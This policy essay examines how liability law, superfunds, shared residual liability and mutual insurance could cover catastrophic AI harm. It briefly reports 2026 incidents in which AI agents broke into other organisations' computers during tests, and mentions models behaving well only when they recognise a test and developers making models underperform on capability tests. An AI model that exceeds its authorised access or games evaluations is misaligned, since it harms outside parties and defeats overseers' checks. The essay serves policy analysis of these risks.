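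Lawsuits can also discourage testing. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer's own safety research may become evidence against it, which gives the developer a reason to limit that research. Weil's plan could make this worse, because a plaintiff could use an internal report of a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe to win $10 billion. Ignorance would not be a complete defence, since Weil would have juries ask what the developer should have known, but that is harder to prove without a report.

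### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a bill for state legislatures to adopt. The institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people;
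- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The bill would count deaths, injuries and property damage that accumulate over twelve months, so it would cover some gradual harm that California's single-incident definition leaves out. It would apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, though legislators could change that threshold. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own, or use contracts to shift liability for damages to its customers. If it published a model's weights, it would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by a copy or a modified version.

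The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only the developer has the evidence. The bill would solve that problem for a disaster costing $5 billion, which the largest developers could pay for. It would do little about a disaster that killed a million people, because it contains no insurance requirement, no fund and no punitive damages of the kind Weil wants. It would also miss many of the warning incidents he wants to use. In his drug trial example, 100 people are injured at a cost to them of $10 million, which is below every threshold in the bill.

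The bill makes an exception for critical infrastructure, for which it sets no minimum loss. A state attorney general could normally seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, but this cap doesn't apply to critical infrastructure. This is the closest the bill comes to penalizing a near miss, because a court could impose a very large penalty for a serious blackout caused by an AI agent even if the damage was cheap to repair.

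An Illinois bill would do almost the opposite, protecting developers from some lawsuits over harm on a similar scale if they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it ignores benefits the developer can't charge for. A published model that finds security flaws might help defenders more than attackers, but its developer would pay for attacks that used it and earn nothing from the ones it prevented. Weil would keep the liability and subsidise the benefits separately.

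Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether victims need a new law. Weil says that in negligence cases, courts consider whether a driver was texting but not whether the trip was worth the risk, so they wouldn't consider whether a developer should have released its model at all. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can consider that question. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan makes a good case that victims could sometimes win under existing law, but the disagreement matters little when a loss far exceeds the developer's assets.

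### Testing before release

When payment can't repair the harm and the threat of payment can't deter it, a government can still try to prevent the step that would cause it. The opinion article in Common Dreams argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. It therefore calls for independent tests before a model is deployed. It also proposes making executives personally liable if they certify a model as safe without due care, and barring the company and its insurers from paying on their behalf. An executive might fear losing her house even if the company's losses were capped, but this threat also depends on a court surviving the disaster.

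Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but also wants regulation that applies before harm occurs. He would have government bodies or neutral outside experts check that developers are properly investigating and reducing the risks. If the law required developers to test for these risks, they could no longer protect themselves from lawsuits by not testing. He warns that models can do serious harm during development or internal use, so a licence required only for public release would come too late to prevent some disasters.

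Weil mainly objects that regulators know less about frontier models than the companies that build them. He expects some rules to be too strict and others too lax. Since nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, he argues, no rules short of a worldwide ban on the most powerful models could guarantee safety. He would rather have a regulator decide how much insurance each model needs, based on the worst harm it could do, and let the company deploy the model if an insurer will cover it. For a model that could kill a million people, the company would need a $14.2 trillion policy, which nobody sells. The regulator would have to accept a much smaller policy or, in effect, ban the model.

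Regulators can reject a dangerous model without knowing how to build a safe one, just as a crash-test engineer can fail a car without designing a better one. The harder problem is whether the tests work, since a model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In the earlier example, a year's delay was worthwhile only if the tests had at least a 13% chance of finding the flaw, and nobody knows whether today's tests would do that well against the most serious flaws. Weil is right that a jury studying a failure knows more than a regulator can know in advance, but if the failure kills a million people, the jury learns this too late to save them.

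Licensing can also be slow and expensive. Weil believes that American regulation almost entirely stifled nuclear power, while the Common Dreams article says that licensing made nuclear power, aviation and medicines safer without destroying those industries. Both are partly right about nuclear power, since American utilities still run their older reactors but have built very few since the 1980s, partly because of high interest rates and cheap gas. A country that licensed AI strictly might also lose developers to places that didn't. To address this, the Common Dreams article proposes an international agreement, which inspectors could enforce because the most advanced chips come from a few factories and training needs huge data centres.

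A regulator that distrusted its own tests could approve a model in stages. It might let a developer offer the model to a few customers for a year but not publish the weights, so that the developer could still shut the model down if the tests had missed something.

Weil accepts that AI models may need approval before release, as medicines do from the Food and Drug Administration, if warning incidents turn out to be rare. He would want any such law to state that it doesn't replace lawsuits. Otherwise a court might decide that a licence protects the developer from liability, and people harmed by an approved model could lose their right to compensation, even for losses the developer could easily pay.

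## Dividing the charge among AI developers when harm cannot be traced

Even good tests will miss some dangerous models, and after a disaster investigators may be unable to tell whose model was involved. A government that wants the industry to pay must then divide the cost among developers who all deny causing the harm. Vermont has a similar problem with climate change, since nobody can say whose oil caused a particular flood. In 2024 it passed a law that charges fossil fuel companies according to their past emissions, and one proposal would apply the same approach to AI.

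### Vermont's climate superfund

Vermont passed its climate superfund law after severe floods in the summer of 2023. Governor Phil Scott let the bill become law without signing it, saying he was concerned about the state taking on the oil industry alone, according to WTOP News' *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026).

Vermont's law applies to companies that extracted fossil fuels or refined crude oil between 1995 and 2024. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Definitions*, a company owes money if the state attributes more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases to it, including what its customers released by burning the fuel. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 metric tons of carbon dioxide, so an oil company would reach the threshold at roughly 2.3 billion barrels. Foreign companies and governments can also owe money,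 unless they have too little connection with Vermont for the US Constitution to allow the charge.

The Vermont General Assembly's *Liability of responsible parties* makes each company strictly liable for

C × (the company's emissions / total emissions)

where C is the cost of the emissions to Vermont and its residents. If C were $1 billion, a company with 5% of the emissions would owe $50 million. Officials estimate a company's emissions by multiplying the amount of fuel it produced by standard factors from the EPA. They don't have to link the company to any flood.

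Legislators also blocked some obvious ways of avoiding the charge. A corporate group counts as one company, and a company that owns at least 10% of another takes on a matching share of that company's emissions. Companies can pay in nine yearly instalments, but the whole balance falls due if a company closes or sells nearly all its assets, unless the buyer takes over the debt.

The statute doesn't specify whose emissions make up the total. If the total includes companies that no longer exist or that Vermont can't collect from, the state bears their share of the cost. If it excludes them, the remaining companies pay that share. The state's environment agency may have to decide this, since the Vermont General Assembly's *Reports; rulemaking* requires it to adopt a method for calculating shares.

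The money will pay for projects such as larger storm drains, stronger roads and home buyouts, according to the Vermont General Assembly's *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery Program*. The fund has no claims process for flood victims, so officials don't have to prove that climate change caused anyone's loss. They do need to know C, the cost to Vermont. The Vermont General Assembly's *State Treasurer report on the cost to Vermont* gives the treasurer until 15 January 2027 to estimate it, a year longer than legislators first allowed.

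### The court challenges

The US Chamber of Commerce and an oil industry group sued Vermont over its climate superfund law in December 2024. The federal government later sued both Vermont and New York, which had passed a similar law. At a hearing in March 2026, Riley Walters of the Justice Department argued that nobody can trace a flood in Vermont to oil from Texas or Saudi Arabia. Vermont replied that raising revenue and protecting residents are traditional powers of a state. The judge reserved her decision, and Vermont's law was still in effect in late September, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026).

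New York's law, which would have collected $75 billion over 25 years, has fared worse. Judge Brenda Sannes ruled against it on 31 August 2026 and Judge Kevin Castel on 23 September, The Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026) reports. They held that federal law governs pollution that crosses state lines, and that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorise a state to charge for it. New York argued that it was seeking compensation for past emissions, not regulating anyone. Judge Sannes found the charge "nearly identical" to claims a federal appeals court had rejected in 2021, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted By CAA* (2026). Both judges also thought charging foreign producers would interfere with foreign policy. New York filed notices of appeal on 23 October.

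The rulings apply directly only in New York, as Mother Jones' *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026) points out, and lawmakers in several other states are still working on similar bills. But the 2021 decision also binds the federal court in Vermont, which belongs to the same federal appeals circuit.

The Supreme Court could change the law for every state. On 5 October it heard *Suncor v. Boulder*, in which oil companies want to stop a Colorado city and county from suing them over climate damage. Justice Samuel Alito recused himself, and the lawsuit can proceed if the other eight justices split evenly, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. The Court had not ruled by 20 November, when Andrée, Christensen and Paul (2026) wrote in *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability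 Rules* that its decision could determine whether New York's law survives.

The Clean Air Act wouldn't block a state from charging AI developers, and Congress has passed no comparable statute for AI. But developers could raise the other objections to New York's charge, which Judge Sannes left undecided. According to Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026), these include claims that the charge violated due process, took property and amounted to an excessive fine.

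### Frazier's AI superfund

In *Building an AI Superfund* (2024), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, suggested that states adapt Vermont's approach for AI. He would charge both AI developers and large companies that adopt AI. If cyberattacks increased over five years and officials could trace a meaningful fraction of them to advances in AI, developers would pay part of what the public spent on recovery. If AI put many people out of work, the employers that contributed most to the job losses would help pay for retraining and family support.

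Frazier expects dividing the bill among developers to be easier than some people think, because so few companies dominate. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 large general-purpose models when he wrote, and some of these had more than 100 million users a month. He answers the objection that only the people who misuse a model should pay by comparing developers to carmakers, who are liable for defective cars but not for accidents that are entirely the driver's fault. He thinks a developer that can't make its model resistant to serious misuse shouldn't release it.

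Charging AI developers is easier to administer when there are few of them, but the number of models or users a company has is a poor measure of how much damage it caused. Suppose cyberattacks rise from 1,000 a year to 1,500. Officials first have to estimate how many of the extra 500 happened because of AI, and then which developers' models were involved. Layoffs are easier to count, although a company that blames AI for job cuts may be making them because it is losing customers.

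Frazier calls it "a big assumption" that anyone could trace the attacks to AI, and he doesn't offer a formula for each developer's share. He advised policymakers to watch how Vermont solved these problems. Two years later, policymakers can learn a lot about lawsuits from the climate laws, but very little about how to divide the charge.

### Why tons of carbon dioxide add up

Vermont can avoid tracing because carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere and much of it stays there for centuries. A ton from Texas warms Vermont as much as a ton from Saudi Arabia, however carefully someone burned the oil. Warming also rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, so a company responsible for 5% of emissions has caused about 5% of the resulting warming. Officials must convert other greenhouse gases to carbon dioxide before adding them to the total, which takes some judgement because the rate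 depends on the period they choose. A ton of methane counts as about 28 tons of carbon dioxide over a century, but about 80 over twenty years.

Nobody has found a similar unit for AI. If officials counted the words each model produced, a million words of recipes would count as much as a million words of attack code. Whether the same words help or harm can also depend on who reads them. Engineers could use a list of flaws in their power station's software to protect the station, while a saboteur could use the same list to attack it.

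Danger doesn't add up across models. Ten models that give a terrorist poor advice about nerve agents may be less useful to him than one that gives good advice. A developer can also produce more text while doing less harm, by refusing dangerous requests and watching for misuse. A charge per word of output would not reward these precautions.

### Market-share liability

Courts have sometimes divided damages among companies by their sales. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors had given pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later and couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills. The California Supreme Court let them sue a group of companies that had made a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay according to its market share unless it could show that it hadn't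 made the pills in question.

Dividing damages by market share is roughly fair because the companies all used the same formula. A company with 20% of the sales probably caused about 20% of the injuries, so over many lawsuits it pays for about as much harm as it caused, even if some of the women it pays were injured by another company's product.

Dividing the charge by market share stops being fair when the products differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose company A makes 80% of a product and company B makes 20%, but B's version is ten times as dangerous. B then causes 71% of the injuries but pays for only 20%. American courts have mostly refused to apply market-share liability to asbestos for this reason. A California appeals court allowed it for asbestos brake pads in 1992 because those products were similar enough.

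Frontier models differ from one another more than brake pads do. Market share might be a reasonable basis for dividing the charge when all popular chatbots cause a harm in much the same way, but it would be a poor one for a cyberattack that only the most capable models could carry out.

DES makers faced many lawsuits, so overcharges in some could cancel out undercharges in others. AI catastrophes would probably be too rare for that. A developer that paid $3 billion towards an attack it had nothing to do with might never be undercharged enough later to make up for it. Vermont has less of this problem because every company it charges has added to the warming.

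### What the 2026 incidents show about tracing

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers and somebody did work out whose agents they were.

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in August.

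On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In both cases the developer identified its own agents. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but it was OpenAI that connected the attack with its tests, a week after the attack ended. A victim's records may show how an attacker got in, but the records of which model was running and what instructions it had are normally on the developer's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic had these records because they ran the tests themselves, so these incidents were about as easy to trace as AI incidents get.

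Attribution therefore depended heavily on the developer's logs and its willingness to check them and report the findings. Dividing untraced losses among the whole industry could weaken that willingness. If a developer causes $10 billion of damage and investigators trace it, the developer owes $10 billion. If they can't, and three developers split the bill equally, it owes $3.3 billion, so losing the logs would save it $6.7 billion. Legislators could respond with a presumption, like those in black lung law, that a developer with missing logs was involved.

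Logs help much less once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer has no record of what people do with their copies. Police who seize an attacker's computer may find the model there, but they are unlikely to seize many computers in hostile countries. A thief who steals unpublished weights can also run them privately, so the developer's records might reveal the theft but not what happened afterwards. It would also be unclear how much the developer should pay, since it is a victim of the theft but may have guarded the weights badly.

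An attacker can also combine models from several developers. Suppose one model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, another writes a program to exploit it, and a third persuades an employee to run the program. Each developer's logs contain only part of the attack, which may look fairly harmless on its own.

Even complete logs wouldn't determine each developer's share in this case. If the attacker needed all three models, removing any one would have prevented the loss. Each developer could then be said to have caused 100% of it, and the shares would add up to 300%. If the attacker could easily have replaced any of the models with a rival's, removing one would have changed nothing, and the shares would add up to zero. An equal split would end the dispute by agreement, without establishing how much of the loss each developer caused.

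### Five ways to divide $10 billion

Suppose untraced AI attacks do $10 billion of damage in a country with three developers. Atlas is a large, careful company. Brook is smaller, has the most capable model and takes more risks. Cinder publishes its model's weights, earns little and does hardly any safety work. The table shows what each would owe under five possible rules.

| Basis for the charge | Atlas, $ billion | Brook, $ billion | Cinder, $ billion |
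|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Revenue ($70, $28 and $2 billion a year) | 7.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Training compute (20, 25 and 5 × 10²⁶ calculations) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Measured dangerous capability (test scores of 60, 80 and 60) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Audited safety practice (10, 40 and 50 safeguards missing out of 100) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Cinder's largest bill is 25 times its smallest, although the company and the attacks are the same in every row. The rules also differ in how closely they track risk and how easily companies could avoid them.

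| Basis | Link to risk | How to evade it | Reward for care | New, foreign and defunct companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | None | Merge with a rival | None | Could ruin new companies |
| Revenue | Weak | Give the model away, or earn the money from other products | None | Easy on new companies; officials can count foreign companies' local sales |
| Training compute | Moderate | Train more efficiently, or under-report | None | Officials would struggle to check training abroad |
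| Dangerous capability | Fairly strong | Make the model do badly on tests | Some, if tests include safeguards | Officials can test any public model, even if its developer is abroad or gone |
| Safety practice | Strong if the audits are good | Produce impressive paperwork | Strong | Auditors need access, which foreign companies may refuse |

Equal shares require no measurement, but Cinder would owe 20 months of revenue. Equal shares would also reward mergers in an industry that already has so few companies. If Atlas and Brook merged, their combined bill would fall from $6.7 billion to $5 billion.

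Dividing the charge in proportion to AI revenue puts the bill on companies that can pay it. However, a free model can do a lot of damage without earning its developer anything, and a company that bundles AI with office software can dispute how much of its income came from the AI. If customers prefer Atlas's models because they are safer, Atlas's bill also goes up as it wins their business.

Training compute is easier to measure, and developers already have reason to track it because coverage under some AI laws depends on it. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but a developer can often match an older model with much less compute, or train a small model cheaply on a large model's answers. A charge based on compute would also be no lower for developers with better safeguards.

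Capability tests come closest to measuring what an attacker could do with a model, but Brook's score of 80 doesn't mean its model is a third more dangerous than one that scores 60. If the attacks required a model that scores at least 70, only Brook's could have carried them out, and the other two companies should owe nothing. Testers would also have to decide whether to leave safeguards on. They probably should when testing Atlas's model, because its customers can't easily remove the safeguards, but not when testing Cinder's, because anyone who has the weights can remove them.

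Dividing the charge according to an audit rewards care directly. If Brook cut its missing safeguards from 40 to 20, its bill would fall from $4 billion to $2.5 billion. Atlas and Cinder would pay the other $1.5 billion, although neither had become less safe. If all three companies halved their missing safeguards, none would pay less. Dividing a fixed bill therefore rewards a company for being safer than its rivals, even if they are all reckless. A set price per missing safeguard, which the government could collect in advance, would avoid this. It would still require a reliable audit, and the Catastrophic Risk Index that Reti and Weil want for their bonds doesn't exist yet.

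A government could multiply each company's capability score by its missing safeguards, much as a car insurer considers both how far people drive and how well. Atlas would then owe $0.9 billion, Brook $4.7 billion and Cinder $4.4 billion. This is probably the most sensible split, but it relies on two measures that nobody has checked against actual losses. Cinder's bill would also exceed two years' revenue, so charging companies closely by risk may produce huge bills that some can't pay.

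Only developers whose models were available at the time of the attacks should pay. It would be unfair for the government to charge a developer founded last month for attacks that happened last year.

Vermont's rule for companies that close might not work well for AI, because another company can get a developer's staff and models without buying the developer. Microsoft did this in 2024, when it hired most of the staff of a start-up called Inflection and licensed its models. Vermont's rule applies when a company sells nearly all its assets, so a deal like that might leave the debt with what remains of the start-up. Foreign developers can be even harder to charge. A company with no American office or customers can publish a model that Americans download. Officials could test the model and calculate a bill, but they would be unlikely to collect it.

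### Is a rough charge better than none?

If the government waits for a fair formula, victims and taxpayers pay in the meantime. Athena Hollins, a Minnesota legislator who sponsored a climate superfund bill, told Mother Jones after the first New York ruling that "these costs are coming". Delay can also leave fewer companies to pay, as it did in coal mining. A fund modeled on Vermont's could spend the money on measures such as better security for hospital computers, without working out which hospital each developer had harmed.

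A rough charge could also encourage developers to keep better evidence. In *Sindell*, a company could escape liability by proving that it hadn't made the pills. If AI developers could do the same by producing complete logs, Atlas would have a strong reason to keep them, since they could spare it a charge of up to $7 billion. Cinder couldn't clear itself this way, because it has no logs of what people do with its published weights. It might be fair for developers who publish weights to bear that charge, but it would also discourage them from sharing harmless models.

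Sharing the charge weakens each company's reason to be careful. If the government divides losses by revenue, Brook pays 28% of any untraced damage. A safety measure that prevents $1 billion of expected damage then saves Brook only $280 million, so Brook wouldn't buy it for $400 million. Atlas would save $700 million but doesn't control Brook's safety measures. Without any charge, though, Brook would save nothing by preventing damage that nobody can trace to it. A shared charge is therefore better for safety than no charge, but much worse than identifying and charging whoever was responsible.

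The harder objection is that charging companies for harm they didn't cause is wrong. Walters's point about traceability is weaker against Vermont's charge on oil companies than it would be against a charge on AI developers, because the oil companies all contributed to climate change. A developer whose model played no part in an attack could quote the Supreme Court's remark in the black lung case about damage unrelated to a company's conduct.

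One possible reply comes from *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), in which New York's highest court made DES companies pay for the risk they had created for the public, even if they could prove that the victim's mother had taken another company's pills. By the same reasoning, Atlas would pay for exposing people to danger, whether or not its model carried out the attack. But this reasoning justifies only charges based on the risk each developer creates, not charges based on revenue or equal shares.

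A modest charge would be easiest to defend for gradual harm to which most developers contribute. It could be based on revenue, with a discount for good audits, and mistakes would be small enough to correct as the evidence improved. Charging innocent companies billions of dollars for one attack is much harder to justify, especially when a different formula could make a company's bill 25 times as large. If the government needed money quickly after such an attack, it could collect provisional payments from every developer. If investigators later found the source, the government would bill that developer and use whatever it could pay to refund the others.

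## Making AI developers cover each other's unpaid losses

Sometimes investigators will know whose model caused a disaster, but the developer won't have enough money to pay for it. Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes making its rivals pay the rest. Three people connected with an AI insurance company would instead have developers join an insurer owned by its members. Both plans would raise more money for victims, but their supporters care at least as much about prevention. They hope that companies that have to pay for each other's disasters will stop each other from causing them.

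### Sending rivals the bill

Friedman's plan copies the insurance guaranty association. When an American insurer goes bankrupt, these state associations pay many of its customers' claims and charge the cost to the other insurers in the state. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes the same arrangement for frontier developers:

1. A court finds a developer liable for a catastrophe.
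2. The developer pays until it has nothing left.
3. The other developers pay the rest, and the riskier ones pay more. A formula estimates each company's riskiness from its computing power, the number of parameters in its models (the values that training adjusts) and its revenue from AI.

Friedman isn't sure that a developer should always have to go broke before its rivals pay. The developer might be close to a safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous company might buy what was left of it. The law could make rivals pay once damages passed a fixed sum or a set share of the developer's capacity to pay, or it could let an official decide.

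A legislature would also have to decide who belongs to the scheme. Friedman points out that a safety rule based on a model's size can miss smaller models that become dangerous, and a membership rule based on size would have the same weakness. But a low threshold would bring in start-ups that can't pay. The law would also need to bill whole corporate groups, as Vermont's climate law does.

Guaranty associations have some advantages that an AI scheme would lack. A state has hundreds of insurers to share the cost, and usually caps what each can owe in a year, commonly at 2% of its premiums. State regulators also monitor insurers' finances and can take over one running short of capital, so insurers don't have to police each other.

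### A $300 billion example

Suppose Brook, the risk-taking company in the earlier example, causes $300 billion of damage and can pay $100 billion. Its rivals are Atlas, Cinder and two new companies, Dover and Elgin. They owe the other $200 billion.

For simplicity, the formula here averages each rival's share of the four companies' computing power, parameters and AI revenue. Atlas has 40% of the computing power, 25% of the parameters and 70% of the revenue, so it owes 45% of the bill. The last column shows what happens if the law makes richer members cover what poorer ones can't pay.

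| Company | Share of the bill | Bill, $ billion | Most it can pay, $ billion | Final payment, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 45% | 90 | 130 | 121 |
| Dover | 27% | 54 | 60 | 60 |
| Elgin | 17% | 34 | 15 | 15 |
| Cinder | 11% | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100% | 200 | 209 | 200 |

The victims get everything they are owed, which is a big improvement on $100 billion. But Brook, Dover, Elgin and Cinder have spent everything they had, and Atlas is left with $9 billion and hardly any competitors. The first disaster has also used up nearly all the money available for a second.

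A yearly limit on payments, like the one guaranty associations have, would save the rivals from ruin. But if they earned $100 billion a year from AI, a 2% limit would mean they paid at most $2 billion a year, and they would need a century to pay the bill.

The example also assumes that the disaster doesn't reduce what the rivals can pay. If investors lost confidence in all AI companies and that amount fell by half, the four rivals could raise $104.5 billion. Victims would then get about $205 billion in total, and none of the five companies would have anything left.

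### Would rivals watch each other?

If Brook has a 1% chance each year of causing this disaster, Atlas's expected loss is $1.21 billion a year, so Atlas has a strong reason to make Brook safer.

Friedman hopes that companies in Atlas's position would share alignment tools, which help keep AI systems under control. A developer may now see little profit in making such tools, because competitors can copy them. Under his plan, the developer would benefit when competitors used its tools, because it would be less likely to be billed for their unpaid losses. This is the most convincing part of his argument, because Atlas could give Brook a tool without seeing Brook's secrets.

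Inspections would be harder to arrange. If they cost $1.5 billion a year and removed the risk, they would save the four rivals a combined $2 billion a year in expected payments. But no company would fund them alone, because even Atlas would save less than $1.5 billion a year. Cinder can lose only $4 billion in the disaster, so it would save $40 million a year and would probably leave the others to fund the inspections.

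Brook would also have to let the inspectors in. The plan gives it little direct reason to agree, because Brook loses its $100 billion whether victims or Atlas bear the remaining loss. It might agree if Atlas accepted inspections too, since Brook could have to help pay for a disaster at Atlas. Atlas could also pay Brook to take more care, but Brook would then profit from looking dangerous.

Rivals could test the models Brook sells, but they couldn't see what it was running internally without its consent. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 did so during their developers' own tests.

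Friedman concedes that his plan would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable. But the plan could make courts less likely to find them liable. With $121 billion at stake, Atlas would have good reason to lend Brook its best lawyers, and less reason to tell a court what it knew about Brook's mistakes.

Like a catastrophe bond, the plan could make developers less careful. Friedman replies that victims and taxpayers already bear the losses a bankrupt developer can't pay. He would move those losses to rivals, who understand the technology and can put pressure on a reckless company. He is right that Atlas is better placed than the public to notice a problem at Brook, but it is much less clear that Atlas could make Brook fix it.

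### An insurer that developers own

A mutual is an insurance company that belongs to its customers. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose one for frontier AI developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They say that courts are slow and that most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers instead of an expert investigation. Their mutual would enforce safety standards, review members' accidents and pay for shared research.

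All three authors have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurance. Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani founded it, and Cristian Trout is a research fellow there. A law requiring developers to buy insurance could bring the company a lot of business. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) says he finished his research before joining and that the company didn't fund it.

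Insurance can make customers careless, but an insurer can counter this by inspecting them, charging risky ones more or refusing to cover them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when these efforts prevent more harm than the carelessness causes.

He expects insurers to help most by preventing catastrophes. A developer already has a business reason to fix a chatbot that invents facts, because customers complain. Preventing a rare disaster attracts few customers, and the work may cause the developer to fall behind its rivals. He finds some support in studies of pollution insurance, which seems to have reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks but sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse.

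Trout would therefore require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion in coverage. The policy would have to cover losses from weapons of mass destruction and critical infrastructure failures, which ordinary policies usually exclude.

Developers also couldn't use a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. Google's captive, for example, would have little power to make Google delay a model. Trout would prefer one specialised insurer for the whole industry, because competing insurers have less reason to pay for safety research that also helps their rivals' customers.

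Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover, for 6% to 10% of the amount covered per year. He doubts they would offer much more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. If the developers refused, the government would make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

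At a premium rate of 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. If five developers joined, the mutual would need two to three years of premiums to fund one full claim. Until then, it would have to rely on extra money from its members or on other insurers.

These sums are too small to worry the largest developers. Anthropic could have paid a $2 billion claim with less than 1% of the money it had available in late 2026. Trout himself doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He used to think the main problem was developers' inability to pay, but he now thinks overconfident founders and the race for customers may matter more.

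The mutual's power would come mainly from the insurance requirement. If developers couldn't operate without cover and only the mutual sold it, the mutual could impose conditions on them or shut them down. Developers would in effect run their own licensing system. They know the technology better than a government agency would, but they also have more to gain from lenient rules.

Trout recognises part of this danger. Courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer could keep claims down by keeping everyone's standards low. He prefers strict liability, under which poor industry standards are no defence.

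### What nuclear operators did

American nuclear operators have shared liability for each other's accidents since 1975, when Congress added the retrospective premium. Trout observes that the shared liability didn't lead them to police each other effectively. They began doing so only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

This seems to be weak evidence against Friedman's plan, which also collects money after a disaster, because the premium was then only $5 million a reactor. The damage to the industry's reputation cost it much more. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*.

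In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experts from other operators, inspect plants, grade them and recommend improvements. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but Trout recounts that it once got an operator's top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

The operators also have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. It mainly covers damage to members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns. An ordinary insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, covers harm to the public. It employs nuclear engineers and charges less for well-run plants, but it was already insuring operators before the Three Mile Island accident. Trout suggests that mutuals may work better than ordinary insurers, though one accident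 is very little evidence for that.

American power reactors have not had another meltdown, and INPO probably deserves some of the credit. But several other things could explain the record:

- The federal regulator tightened its rules after the accident, and it can close a plant. Trout considers the threat of stricter regulation crucial to keeping INPO effective.
- Many utilities had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers.
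- A reactor earns nothing while it is out of service, so operators had a financial reason to prevent breakdowns.
- Reactors change slowly, which gave operators decades to learn from experience with similar equipment.

Peer review has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the federal regulator had caught it in time.

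Shared interests can also encourage secrecy. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies started to come out. According to Trout, they settled abruptly because other nuclear operators wanted to avoid more bad publicity. The settlement may have protected the industry, but the public learned less about what had gone wrong. AI developers that had to cover a rival's unpaid losses under Friedman's plan would have even more reason to want such a settlement.

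*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, also describes how a fire insurance mutual founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build with brick. It credits an insurers' institute with contributing to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the 20th century. But insurers set up that institute only in 1959, when the death rate had already been falling for decades.

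### Trade secrets and antitrust law

A nuclear plant can show a visiting engineer how it maintains its pumps without losing much business, but an AI developer could lose its lead by showing a rival how it trains its best model. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an opinion article by a member of INPO's advisory board, acknowledges that developers won't want to lend their best engineers or expose their intellectual property. It proposes hiring engineers who care about AI safety to work as permanent, well-paid reviewers.

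That would be safer than sending in a rival's staff, especially if the law made reviewers wait before taking jobs with competitors. But a good reviewer will still remember what worked elsewhere, so developers might hide the details that reviewers most need to see.

Antitrust law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors. A promise to share safety tools would probably be legal. An agreement that all members will delay their next models for six months would be much harder to defend, because customers would have to wait and no member would fall behind the others. Friedman thinks courts would accept genuine safety agreements, but he would add an explicit exemption to the law to remove any doubt.

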